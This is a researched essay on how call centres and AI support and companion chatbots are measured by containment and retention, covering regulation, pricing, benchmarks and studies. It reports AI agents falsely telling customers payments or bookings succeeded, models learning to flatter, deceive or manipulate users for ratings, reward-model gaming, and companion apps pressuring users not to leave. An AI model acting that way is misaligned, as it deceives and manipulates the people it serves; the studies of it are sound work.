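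The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a proposal released in March, cites the cable target and would add rules for phone, mobile, cable and satellite-television companies. The rules would also cover internet service from those companies or their affiliates. Callers who reached an agent abroad could ask for one in the United States. The companies would have to report how many calls they transferred, how long those callers waited and how many calls dropped. The proposed text for satellite companies sets no specific penalty, so the FCC would presumably rely on its general enforcement powers.

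This right would apply only once a foreign agent was on the line, so someone stuck in an automated menu couldn't use it. The proposal also says it doesn't seek comment on regulating AI specifically.

The proposed waiting-time rule would also be easy to satisfy. It would require that transferred callers wait no longer than people who called a US center directly. If direct callers waited 40 minutes, transferred callers could wait 40 minutes on top of the time they had spent before the transfer. The FCC asked whether to add a fixed limit on the wait, and whether a transfer is complete when the phone rings in the United States or only when someone answers.

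Final public comments were due June 22, 2026, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice Announcing Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The known designs under each rule

The table compares Spain's general rule with the two pending American ones. The Senate column assumes that the company uses AI to answer calls.

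| Design | Spain | Senate bill | FCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu never mentions an agent | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| The system treats zero as an error | Not allowed if it blocks the request | Allowed only if callers can ask another way | Allowed |
| Callers must explain their problem before a transfer | Probably not allowed | Probably not allowed | Allowed before an agent answers |
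| Callers wait an hour for an agent | Allowed for a small share of callers | Unclear | Allowed if direct callers wait as long |
| The system hangs up after repeated errors | Probably not allowed | Not allowed if the caller has asked for an agent | Allowed |

Spain's rule may allow some questions before a transfer. A system could put the caller in the queue at once and ask about the problem during the wait, so that the call goes to the right department. Making the transfer depend on an answer would conflict with the right to ask for a person at any moment.

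Spanish law is less clear about systems that hang up after repeated errors. Its explicit ban covers only disconnections because of long waits. But the law separately protects the request to speak to a person, and a system that hangs up on someone pressing zero to reach an agent prevents that request.

### What a guaranteed person costs

One objection to all these rules is that companies would have to hire more people. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 callers wanted an agent and the company had staff for 20, so it could shorten the queue by disabling the zero key. Spain's law forbids that, so the company has to either hire more agents or improve the automated system until fewer callers need one. Some callers who would have managed with the system will now ask for a person, which adds to the cost.

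The required service hours could also be expensive. Spanish companies must offer customer service during their business hours, which the law defines for online sellers as the hours when customers can make purchases. Read literally, this definition would require a web shop that takes orders all night to have someone answering the phone overnight.

The preamble to the Spanish law defends the new duties as the minimum needed to protect consumers. It also argues that companies could have resolved many of the complaints that now reach public authorities. If so, taxpayers and customers already bear part of the cost. Lawmakers made some concessions to smaller companies, such as exempting small energy and phone retailers with less than 5% of the market from providing round-the-clock service for outages.

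The American proposals cost more per agent because they require a person in the United States. The FCC puts the average annual salary of a customer service representative at about $2,900 in India and $5,100 in the Philippines. Its lower estimate for the United States is $46,400, which is 9 to 16 times as much. The FCC suggests capping the share of calls that foreign agents handle, perhaps at 30%, and argues that this would balance better service against the cost to companies. It also asks whether to phase the cap in and whether waiting times would rise. It invites companies to propose cheaper alternatives, including ones that use AI, citing a letter from the trade association INCOMPAS.

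A cap on the share of calls that foreign agents handle could also encourage containment. Suppose that out of 100 calls, the automated system contains 40, American agents take 36, and foreign agents take 24. Foreign agents then handle 40% of the calls that reach a person. To get below 30%, the company could hire more Americans, or it could contain nine more of the calls bound for foreign agents, which would leave foreign agents with 15 of 51 calls, or 29%. The FCC hasn't decided how to count calls. If it included contained calls, the company would already comply at 24%. Under either method, the company could lower its foreign share by containing more of the calls bound for foreign agents.

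## AI phone and chat agents judged by the same measure

Spain's law and the Senate bill both cover AI systems, and many companies now use large language models for customer service. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can hold unscripted conversations. They can solve more problems than the old menus could, but companies still judge them largely by how often a human has to get involved.

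*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an old and a new system for answering bank customers' questions in a support chat about bonuses for inviting friends. The old bot followed a fixed tree, matching each message to one of 20 scenarios and then looking up a record or sending a prewritten text. The new system is a language model with seven tools, which let it look up the customer's applications and offers, find an application that the bank failed to link to a friend, and search the bank's rules. After each lookup, the model decides whether to look up something else, answer, ask the customer a question, or hand the conversation to a human.

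Those tools only read records, but other systems can change them. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* describes an AI agent that can reset a password or book a meeting. The AI agents tested in *VAmoS Part Deux* can take payments, set up installments and switch a customer to paperless billing. Phone menus could take payments twenty years ago, but callers had to fit their requests to the menu options.

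A high containment rate is therefore less suspicious than it used to be, since more of the contained customers may have got what they wanted. AWS's *Analytics dashboard*, a guide to Amazon's AI agents for health care, still lists "task containment rate" among its four headline figures and defines it as the percentage of tasks resolved without a transfer to a human. Stoianov and colleagues call the share of conversations closed without a human "automation" and point out that a closed conversation isn't necessarily resolved.

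Some dashboards now show both the handoff rate and a success rate. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides eight new metrics* (2026) announced a "goal success rate" for Amazon's general call-center product, along with a score for whether the AI agent's statements match its sources. According to AWS's *AI Agent performance dashboard*, the success rate appears next to the handoff rate, so a manager can see if handoffs are falling but success isn't rising.

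### When silence counts as a resolution

A chat customer who gets an answer and writes nothing more has either solved the problem or given up, as has a caller who hangs up in a phone menu. Vendors need a rule for counting these chats because many of them charge per resolution. The table compares the rules for Fin, an AI agent sold by the software company Intercom, with those of HubSpot and Zendesk and those in Gorgias' *How metrics are calculated*, Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*.

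| Vendor or product | What happens if the customer falls silent after an answer | Does the client pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Counts as resolved after 24 hours | Yes, $0.99 |
| HubSpot | Counts as resolved after 72 hours if the AI agent shared a source or performed an action | Yes, in credits |
| Gorgias | Counts as automated after 72 hours without a handover | Yes |
| Zendesk | After 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and labels it "verified" or "contained" | Only if verified |
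| Microsoft | Counts as "resolved implied" when the session times out, unless the system was waiting for the customer's input | The rule is for reporting |
| Atlassian | Counts as resolved only if the answer was complete and a language model agrees | Billing is to follow later |

According to Fin's pricing page, when a frustrated customer "just leaves" after an answer, Intercom counts this as an assumed resolution and charges the client for it. The client pays nothing if the system detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human, or if its last message was a question that the customer never answered. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help.

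HubSpot waits longer, 72 hours, before it counts a resolution, but its rule is looser in other ways. Only a handoff the visitor triggers, for instance by asking for a human, prevents a conversation from counting as resolved. A conversation can still count if an employee sees it going badly and takes over. After the 72 hours, nothing changes the status, including negative feedback from the customer.

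Microsoft counts requests for a human better than most phone systems did. If a customer asks for one, the session counts as escalated even if the customer never reaches anybody. The software also separates escalations that the company planned, such as those for money transfers of more than $25,000, from those that happen because the system has failed several times. The Postal Service could have used this distinction for its referrals to specialists. But the software can still count a session as "resolved implied" when a customer leaves after a wrong answer.

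Zendesk's billing rule is among the strictest of these, because silence alone isn't enough, but its reporting has become less strict. Until May 2026, the automated resolution rate on its dashboards included only verified resolutions. It now includes contained ones too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 are small talk, 30 go to a human, 15 are contained and 45 are verified. The old rate would be 45% and the new one 60%, with no change in how many customers got help. Zendesk warned clients that their rates might rise, and the dashboard still shows the two groups separately. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so managers looking at the chart now won't see a jump in May.

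A language model that reads the conversation should catch many of the failures that a timer misses, but it will miss some. Stoianov and colleagues built such a judge to decide whether a reply dealt with what the customer wanted, and compared it with human reviewers on 270 replies. It caught 75% of the errors that most of the reviewers had marked, and about a third of the errors it reported were false alarms. Zendesk's judge may be better or worse, but no judge that has only the text can tell whether the customer phoned the company an hour later.

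evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, raised this gap on Intercom's user forum. A customer who decides that Fin's answer didn't help may send an e-mail three days later, and nothing connects that e-mail to the "resolved" chat. Nobody in the thread had measured how often this happens. One user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited the resolutions and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling. That is reassuring, though the same user mostly blamed the customers for these cases, and an audit that relies on reading chats will miss people who left quietly. (evidueMaker was thinking of selling a product that checks resolutions, so had a reason to look for a problem.)

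### What payment per resolution rewards

Fees for each completed case, like the one in SpeechCycle's patent, are now a common way to sell AI agents.

Suppose an AI agent handles 100 chats at Fin's price of $0.99. It helps 60 customers, 25 ask for a human and get one, and 15 leave without help or complaint. The vendor earns $74.25, of which $14.85 comes from the 15 who left without help. If a change in wording leads 10 of the 25 to give up before they ask for a human, the vendor earns $84.15.

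The company that bought the AI agent gains even more from this change than the vendor does. It pays an extra $9.90 but avoids $135 in wages and other costs, at Gartner's median cost of $13.50 for a contact with staff. Only the ten customers lose at first, but the company loses money later if they come back through another channel or stop buying.

Intercom's Fin hands over to a human by default when a customer asks for one or seems frustrated, even though Intercom earns nothing from those handoffs. Intercom does earn $0.99 when the client has set up a procedure that ends in a handoff, such as collecting the details of a claim before an employee decides on it. It therefore has no financial reason to avoid these planned transfers.

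Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that payment by results aligns the vendor's incentives with the client's. Sierra, which also sells AI agents, agrees with each client in advance on what counts as a result, and in most cases charges nothing for an escalated conversation. The argument is sound for the vendor and the client, but whether this pricing also helps the customer depends on how results are defined, and the customer has no part in defining them.

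Decagon, a competitor, offers both kinds of pricing and prefers to charge for every conversation. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024) asks whether a frustrated customer who stops responding should count as resolved. Jiang says that most of Decagon's clients choose to pay per conversation, partly to avoid disputes over such cases. Charging per conversation removes the vendor's reward for counting failures as successes, but it also earns the vendor a second fee when an unhelped customer comes back.

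Paying only for verified resolutions seems to be the best rule in the table for customers. Its weakness is that the vendor runs the model that determines what to bill. A client could check the model's results fairly cheaply by surveying a random sample of the customers.

Clients notice the problem. In a 2025 thread on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the user bosbeest objected that support staff shouldn't have to steer customers into saying the right words for the system to classify a conversation correctly. Bosbeest thought Intercom should solve that problem.

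### A support system trained on checked claims

The bank's new chat system is a good test of whether automation and quality can rise together, because Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech measured both in a randomized trial and published the reward they used.

Training such a system the obvious way, by having it imitate human agents' past replies, would teach it to tell customers things it has no way of checking, because human agents can see records that it can't. The researchers had another AI program split 2,760 past replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for evidence for each one. It found full support for only 74.8% of the claims.

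So the researchers used only the supported claims as a target. They took 4,270 past conversations and had the model, an open Chinese one called Qwen3.6-27B, make eight attempts at the next reply in each. Another language model scored the attempts, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, as on Orange's repair line, but Orange's program could choose only among sentences that designers had written, while this one can change anything it says. The core of the reward for a written reply is

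reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p measures how well the evidence the AI agent looked up supports its reply, and c measures how much of the human agent's verified information the reply includes. A fully supported reply earns 0.3 if it includes none of that information and 1 if it includes all of it. If p is 0.5, a complete reply earns only 0.5. The researchers also added a small bonus for consulting the right documents and penalties for faults such as breaking privacy rules or missing the point of the question. They also lowered c when a reply missed the point.

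Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only completeness, a judge flagged 76.7% of the answers for unsupported statements or broken rules. When they rewarded only support, the figure fell to 24.8%, but the model became more evasive, and only 62% of its replies dealt with what the customer wanted. The judge flagged 8.6% of the final version's answers, and 71.5% of its replies dealt with the customer's request.

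This reward gives no credit for keeping a conversation away from human agents. The bank considered automation afterwards, when it tested several versions on real customers for nine days. The version it chose had the highest automation rate of the three it had trained itself, at 84.4%, and also the fewest critical errors.

The bank then compared this version with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each and customers assigned at random.

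| | Old bot | New AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human agent | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Human agents' time per conversation | 110 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer made contact again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with a consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

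Automation rose by 17.5 percentage points while errors fell by almost two thirds. The reviewers who counted the errors didn't know which system had written each reply, which makes the result more convincing. If the new system had raised automation by frustrating customers until they left, repeat contacts would probably have risen too, unless many of those customers never tried again.

However, the old bot was easy to improve on, and a bank that started with a better one would have had less to gain. Most of the old bot's errors were actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which reviewers found in 17.1% of its conversations and 1.5% of the new system's.

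Customers rated the new system slightly lower than the old one, but the differences were not statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten got a rating. Perhaps customers judge a support chat mostly by whether they get their bonus, so a correct explanation of why they won't get it doesn't earn a high rating.

Judging by repeat contacts, the automation rate is still far higher than the resolution rate. In the new system, 19.2% of conversations involved a human agent, but 39.8% led to another contact within five days. If both figures cover the same conversations, at least a fifth of all conversations closed without a human and then led to another contact, and at most 60% closed without a human and did not. Some of the customers who made contact again will have had a new question. For the old bot, the same calculation gives a maximum of 57%. The actual difference between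 the two systems could be larger than the difference between these maximums, but the rise in automation doesn't by itself show that 17.5% more customers had their problem solved.

The human agents' workload also fell by less than one would expect from the automation rate. The share of conversations that reached them dropped by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but their time averaged over all conversations dropped by only a third, because the ones they still handled took longer, a little over six minutes on average, up from five. USPS OIG had warned of the same effect in its package-tracking estimate, noting that automation removes the easy cases first.

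After the test, the bank put the new system into regular use. In the four full weeks with figures, from late September to mid-October 2026, average automation was between 84.4% and 87.8%. Reviewers found errors in 12% of 13,615 consultations, a somewhat higher rate than in the test but less than half the old bot's. The average rating was about 4.1, lower than for either system in the test. The mix of customers may have changed, so none of these differences is firm evidence that the system got better or worse.

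Stoianov and colleagues studied one narrow topic at one company, and their AI agent couldn't change anything in a customer's account. Their results show that a company can automate more without reducing accuracy, at least if it starts with a poor bot and checks the answers as carefully as they did.

### Voice agents in simulated calls

Phone calls are harder, particularly when the AI agent has to act on an account. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, another AI plays an electricity company's customer, who makes two to four requests per call, such as questioning a bill and then paying it. The AI agent has to verify the caller, use 16 tools correctly and follow the company's rules. The researchers ran 14 systems on 100 such tasks, three times each.

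The completion rates of 17.3% to 44.7% come from a strict test in which a call passes only if the AI agent does everything right. The systems almost never opened an account before verifying the caller, but they made the correct changes to the account in only 54.8% of calls. Completion fell from 56% for calls with two requests to 24% for those with four, although the longer calls may also have contained harder requests.

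The systems rarely transferred calls to a human. They transferred 7.6% of calls from angry customers and 4.1% of calls from calm ones, even though the angry customers had no instruction to ask for a person. A company that looked only at transfers would have reported containment above 92% for both groups, but only 29% of calls succeeded across all the systems.

Asking the customers wouldn't have revealed most of the failures either. The simulated customer treated its goal as met in 2,072 calls, and 54% of those had failed. Typically, the AI agent said it had recorded a payment when it had recorded nothing or the wrong amount. Real people might be more suspicious, but they can't see the company's database either. So even a "confirmed" resolution is doubtful when the customer has asked for an action. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread made the same point about refunds and suggested comparing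 what the AI agent promised with the billing records. When a human agent mentioned a refund, the company could usually assume the agent had at least tried to make it.

### Transfers in benchmarks and in training

A good AI agent should transfer customers it can't help and keep those it can, but current tests measure needless transfers much better than failures to transfer. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, an agent fails a task if it transfers the caller before making the requested changes. No task requires a transfer, however, so an agent that never transferred anyone would not be penalized.

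*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice systems on 213 scenarios from airlines, human resources and IT support. A call counts as complete only if it leaves the database in exactly the expected state, so one missing or extra change means failure. A needless transfer would fail this test if it left a requested change undone. The benchmark also scores whether the AI agent stuck to the facts and said names and numbers correctly, and separately whether the call was pleasant. None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience.

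The judge that Stoianov and colleagues used to evaluate replies comes closer to testing for both missed and unnecessary transfers. It marks a reply as a failure if it ignores a request for a human, and during development the researchers also used it to check whether a handoff was appropriate. But the published score doesn't separate transfer errors from other faults, such as an irrelevant answer or a failure to acknowledge that the customer is upset.

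Their training reward is harsher on handoffs. A handoff can earn points if the customer's latest message contains words that ask for a human. Without such words, it can earn points only if the question requires no search of the bank's rules and none of the eight attempts looked up the customer's records. All other handoffs earn zero. An eligible handoff earns less if another attempt produced a higher-scoring written reply. By contrast, the program by Rajendran and colleagues earned something every time it used a human.

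Suppose a customer writes, "You've told me this twice and it's still wrong." The sensible response may well be to transfer the customer to a human, but the customer hasn't asked for one. Under this reward, a transfer would probably earn nothing, while another partly supported explanation would earn something, minus a penalty for ignoring the customer's frustration. A model trained this way could learn to keep explaining when it should transfer the customer.

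Some evidence suggests that training pushed the model toward answering. The researchers tested it on 500 past conversations that the old bot had failed to handle and a human had taken over. A version trained to imitate another language model handed 11% of them to a human and sent 23% back to general routing. The final version answered 89% in writing, leaving 11% for handoffs, returns to routing and clarifying questions combined. It dealt with the customer's request in 71.5% of cases, compared with 80.4% for the imitating version. Some of that drop could come from ignored requests for a human, but it could just as well come from irrelevant answers.

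Neither this evidence nor the voice benchmarks show that the AI agent resists or delays transfers. In the live test, 11.7% of its conversations included a request for a human, almost the same as the old bot's 11.8%, so there is no sign that it discouraged people from asking. It is also instructed to hand over when a customer explicitly asks. Stoianov and colleagues don't report how many times customers had to ask or how long they then waited. The bank could settle the question by counting the messages between the first request and the handoff in the chats it already has.

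Other companies publish less about how they train their systems. *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents*, by Henderson, describes how PolyAI, which sells voice systems, trains its model on entire simulated calls. The company rewards the model for getting callers to their goal, using the right functions, and avoiding repetition and frustration. It is encouraging that the list includes no reward for containment, but it also includes none for a correct transfer, so it is unclear what reward the model gets when the caller's goal requires a human.

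### Disputed claims about real deployments

Some companies' large claims about savings from AI agents haven't held up well. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized, and admitted its assessment of the jobs had been wrong.

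The bank's own numbers should have raised doubts. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time jobs come to 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Few calls to a bank take that long, so even if the bot did everything the bank said, it wouldn't have replaced 45 people unless those people also did a lot of other work. The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls, because a bot can keep 2,000 calls a week away from agents while the total rises, for instance if some of those callers phone again.

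The dispute about Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is more about quality. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries and customer satisfaction similar to human agents', which is better evidence than a containment rate alone. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could always reach a human.

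Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. These claims don't necessarily contradict Siemiatkowski's admission, because an assistant can handle most chats well and the rest badly. If most customers have simple questions, the bad chats could easily have little effect on average satisfaction. All the figures come from Klarna, though, which had an interest in impressing investors before and after it went public in September 2025.

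The US Social Security Administration, which uses automated assistants on its phone lines, reported in 2025 that the average wait on its national number had fallen sharply. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected that this average left out the time people spent waiting for a callback. If, for example, 40 out of 100 callers hold for 8 minutes and the other 60 get a callback after 90 minutes, the average wait on hold is 8 minutes, but the average time until a caller speaks to someone is about 57 minutes. Neither average would include callers who settled for the automated assistant to avoid waiting.

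## How containment compares with rewarding assistants for keeping users

A company that tracks containment wants callers to leave without reaching an agent. Companies that sell companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, usually want users to stay. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they track retention, meaning how long people keep talking and whether they come back.

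With both containment and user retention, a company scores its system by what people do in response to it. What they do depends partly on whether the system helped, but also on how easily they can leave or reach someone else, how they feel, and what they believe has happened. The system can influence all of these, so it can raise its score by helping people or by changing what they are able or willing to do.

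| | Containment | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Whether the call went to an agent | Whether the user replied or came back |
| What the company gains | Lower wage costs | More revenue |
| What leaving counts as | Success | Failure |
| How to score higher by helping | Solve the problem | Offer conversations people are glad to have |
| How to score higher without helping | Make agents hard to reach | Make leaving difficult or awkward |

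A hang-up therefore raises the containment rate and lowers a score based on keeping users, but neither measures whether the person got what they wanted. The next table shows how each would score five things a person might do after a reply.

| What the person does | Got what they wanted? | Containment | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the system and leaves | Yes | Success | Failure |
| Gives up and leaves | No | Success | Failure |
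| Asks the same question again | No | Undecided | Success |
| Stays because they enjoy talking | Yes | Undecided | Success |
| Turns to a human instead | Unknown | Failure | Failure |

The two measures are alike in the last row. Both penalize a system for sending someone to another person, even when that would be the best thing to do. A phone system loses a contained call when it transfers a caller to an agent, and a companion app loses conversation time when a user logs off to call a friend.

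*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, makes a similar point about engagement. It argues that a system's metrics fail to capture most risks, but that with manipulation "the metrics may constitute the risk", because a manipulative robot would score well on them.

### Chatbots tuned for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early account of tuning a chatbot for retention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the small model scored highest.

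This rule counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if the user enjoyed the conversation and left to go to bed. Irvine and colleagues reasonably assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. But the rule depends on longer conversations being a sign that users are captivated, and some users might keep talking because they are trying to correct a misunderstanding.

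The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% in live tests. A 30-day test on new users compared three versions of the reward: one predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
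|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 out of 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% means 13 were.

The reward that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest people. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because someone who asks for a different reply is complaining about the first one, while someone who ends a conversation may be stopping only because it's late. A phone company can similarly choose between counting contained calls and counting callers who asked for an agent and didn't get one.

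Meta has since done this on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased both how often people used the chatbots, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%.

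The eighth, version 12, shows how such tuning can go wrong. Meta couldn't train directly on a week of user behavior, so it trained reward models to predict which replies people would find engaging. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual. But use per person fell by 2.9%. Tuning had raised the chatbot's scores without making it more engaging, and the chatbot also used many more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

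That safeguard protects the engagement figures from a faulty reward model, but it doesn't help users if the figures themselves are misleading. Nie and colleagues did track other qualities, and many improved. Their chatbots refused fewer harmless requests, lectured people less and stuck to their assigned characters better, so some of the extra use probably came from better conversations. Similarly, satisfaction with the Postal Service's phone line rose along with containment. But Meta's published measures don't include whether people were later glad they had stayed, or whether they had been trying to leave.

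The Meta researchers also built a model that predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes, much like Chai's, and another that predicted a thumbs-up. They decided that neither was safe to use as a direct training reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night, so a system trained on those ratings could learn to flatter. Meta used the two predictions only to help choose training examples.

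### What systems learn from users' approval

A thumbs-up depends on what the user knows, though it seems a better signal than a reply because the user is giving an opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one test, which resembles customer service, a user asks an assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated user tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error.

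The assistant learned three ways around this. It could claim the booking had gone through, act as if it hadn't tried yet and ask for more details, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A customer who decides not to travel won't find out that the booking system was broken, and may be grateful for the advice.

The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered people away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. In other tests, they mixed in standard safety data, which in some cases made up 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

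In another experiment, the model advised simulated users who were tempted by things like drugs or theft. Only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The problem would barely have shown up in an average over all users.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. Their results show what training can produce under those conditions, but not how common the conditions are. But like the simulated users, people who use a real booking assistant can't see its error messages. In the simulated calls to an electricity company described earlier, customers often believed that the AI agent had carried out a request when it hadn't.

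OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

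OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the biggest cause.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the evaluations and the trial. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns, even when trial results look good. Phone companies faced a similar choice between a rate that covers every call and the opinions of a few people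 who had listened to some of them.

A model's behavior can also change without any training. *CogManip* (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 extra goals, such as prolonging the conversation, making the user more dependent, or steering the user toward a particular option. The model then relied more on emotional control tactics. Because of the mix of goals, the result isn't only about retention, but it suggests that a company could get manipulative replies just by writing a sales target into a chatbot's instructions.

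### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which signals to the system that they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. In long conversations, the share could be above half.

They then tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

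| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras. That fits the idea that the tactics come from commercial incentives, though the comparison rests on only one app.

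The audit doesn't show how the apps came to reply this way. A reward for continued conversation could produce such replies without anyone planning them. Suppose a user says they have to go, and the chatbot drafts four replies. Three are ordinary goodbyes that 5% of users would answer, and the fourth is a promise to reveal one more thing, which 60% would answer. A program that picks the reply most likely to get an answer will send the fourth. But Chai, which had published this kind of reward two years earlier, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five commercial apps, though it may have changed its system since. The tactics could also come from the company's instructions to the model, the fiction in the model's training data, or the people who write the characters.

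The replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and got one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale up to 100.

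| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The neutral reply had slightly different wording in the two experiments.)

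The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4%, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, and some were annoyed, such as one who answered "weirdo...". The simplest version of Chai's rule would have counted the chatbot's reply as engaging in all these cases. Similarly, a caller who keeps pressing zero stays in the automated system without wanting to.

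A longer-term measure would discourage some of these tactics but not all. People who read the clingy or forceful replies said they were more likely to quit, so a company that tracked 30-day retention might learn to avoid them. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit, so retention figures would give a company no reason to drop it.

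Interviews give some idea of what this is like over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that followed every answer with another question and kept asking for reassurance. One participant had decided to delete her app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When another tried to end the relationship, the companion threatened to kill itself, and she was too frightened to try another AI relationship.

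The companion that threatened suicide was a character created by another user and based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from any attempt to retain her. The researchers also contacted people who had posted about their experiences online, and these people may have had more dramatic stories than most. The interviews are therefore evidence that these things happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

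Follow-up questions are harder to judge than threats, because a good listener asks them too. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, complained that every chat ended in a series of questions, as if the practice were borrowed from social media. One could check whether the user's answers change the help the chatbot gives, just as one could check whether a caller's answers to a phone system's questions before a transfer change anything.

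Several benchmarks now look for such behavior in the text itself, so they don't depend on what the user does next. They define it quite differently:

- Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, found "user retention" in 77% of replies from 14 models, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. By this they mean that a chatbot fosters a false sense of friendship, not that it stops anyone from leaving. They also wrote the prompts to provoke such replies, and the models are now old.
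- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, and phrases like "I'm always here for you". That last one seems harmless when a chatbot writes it once, but less so if it ends every conversation that way.
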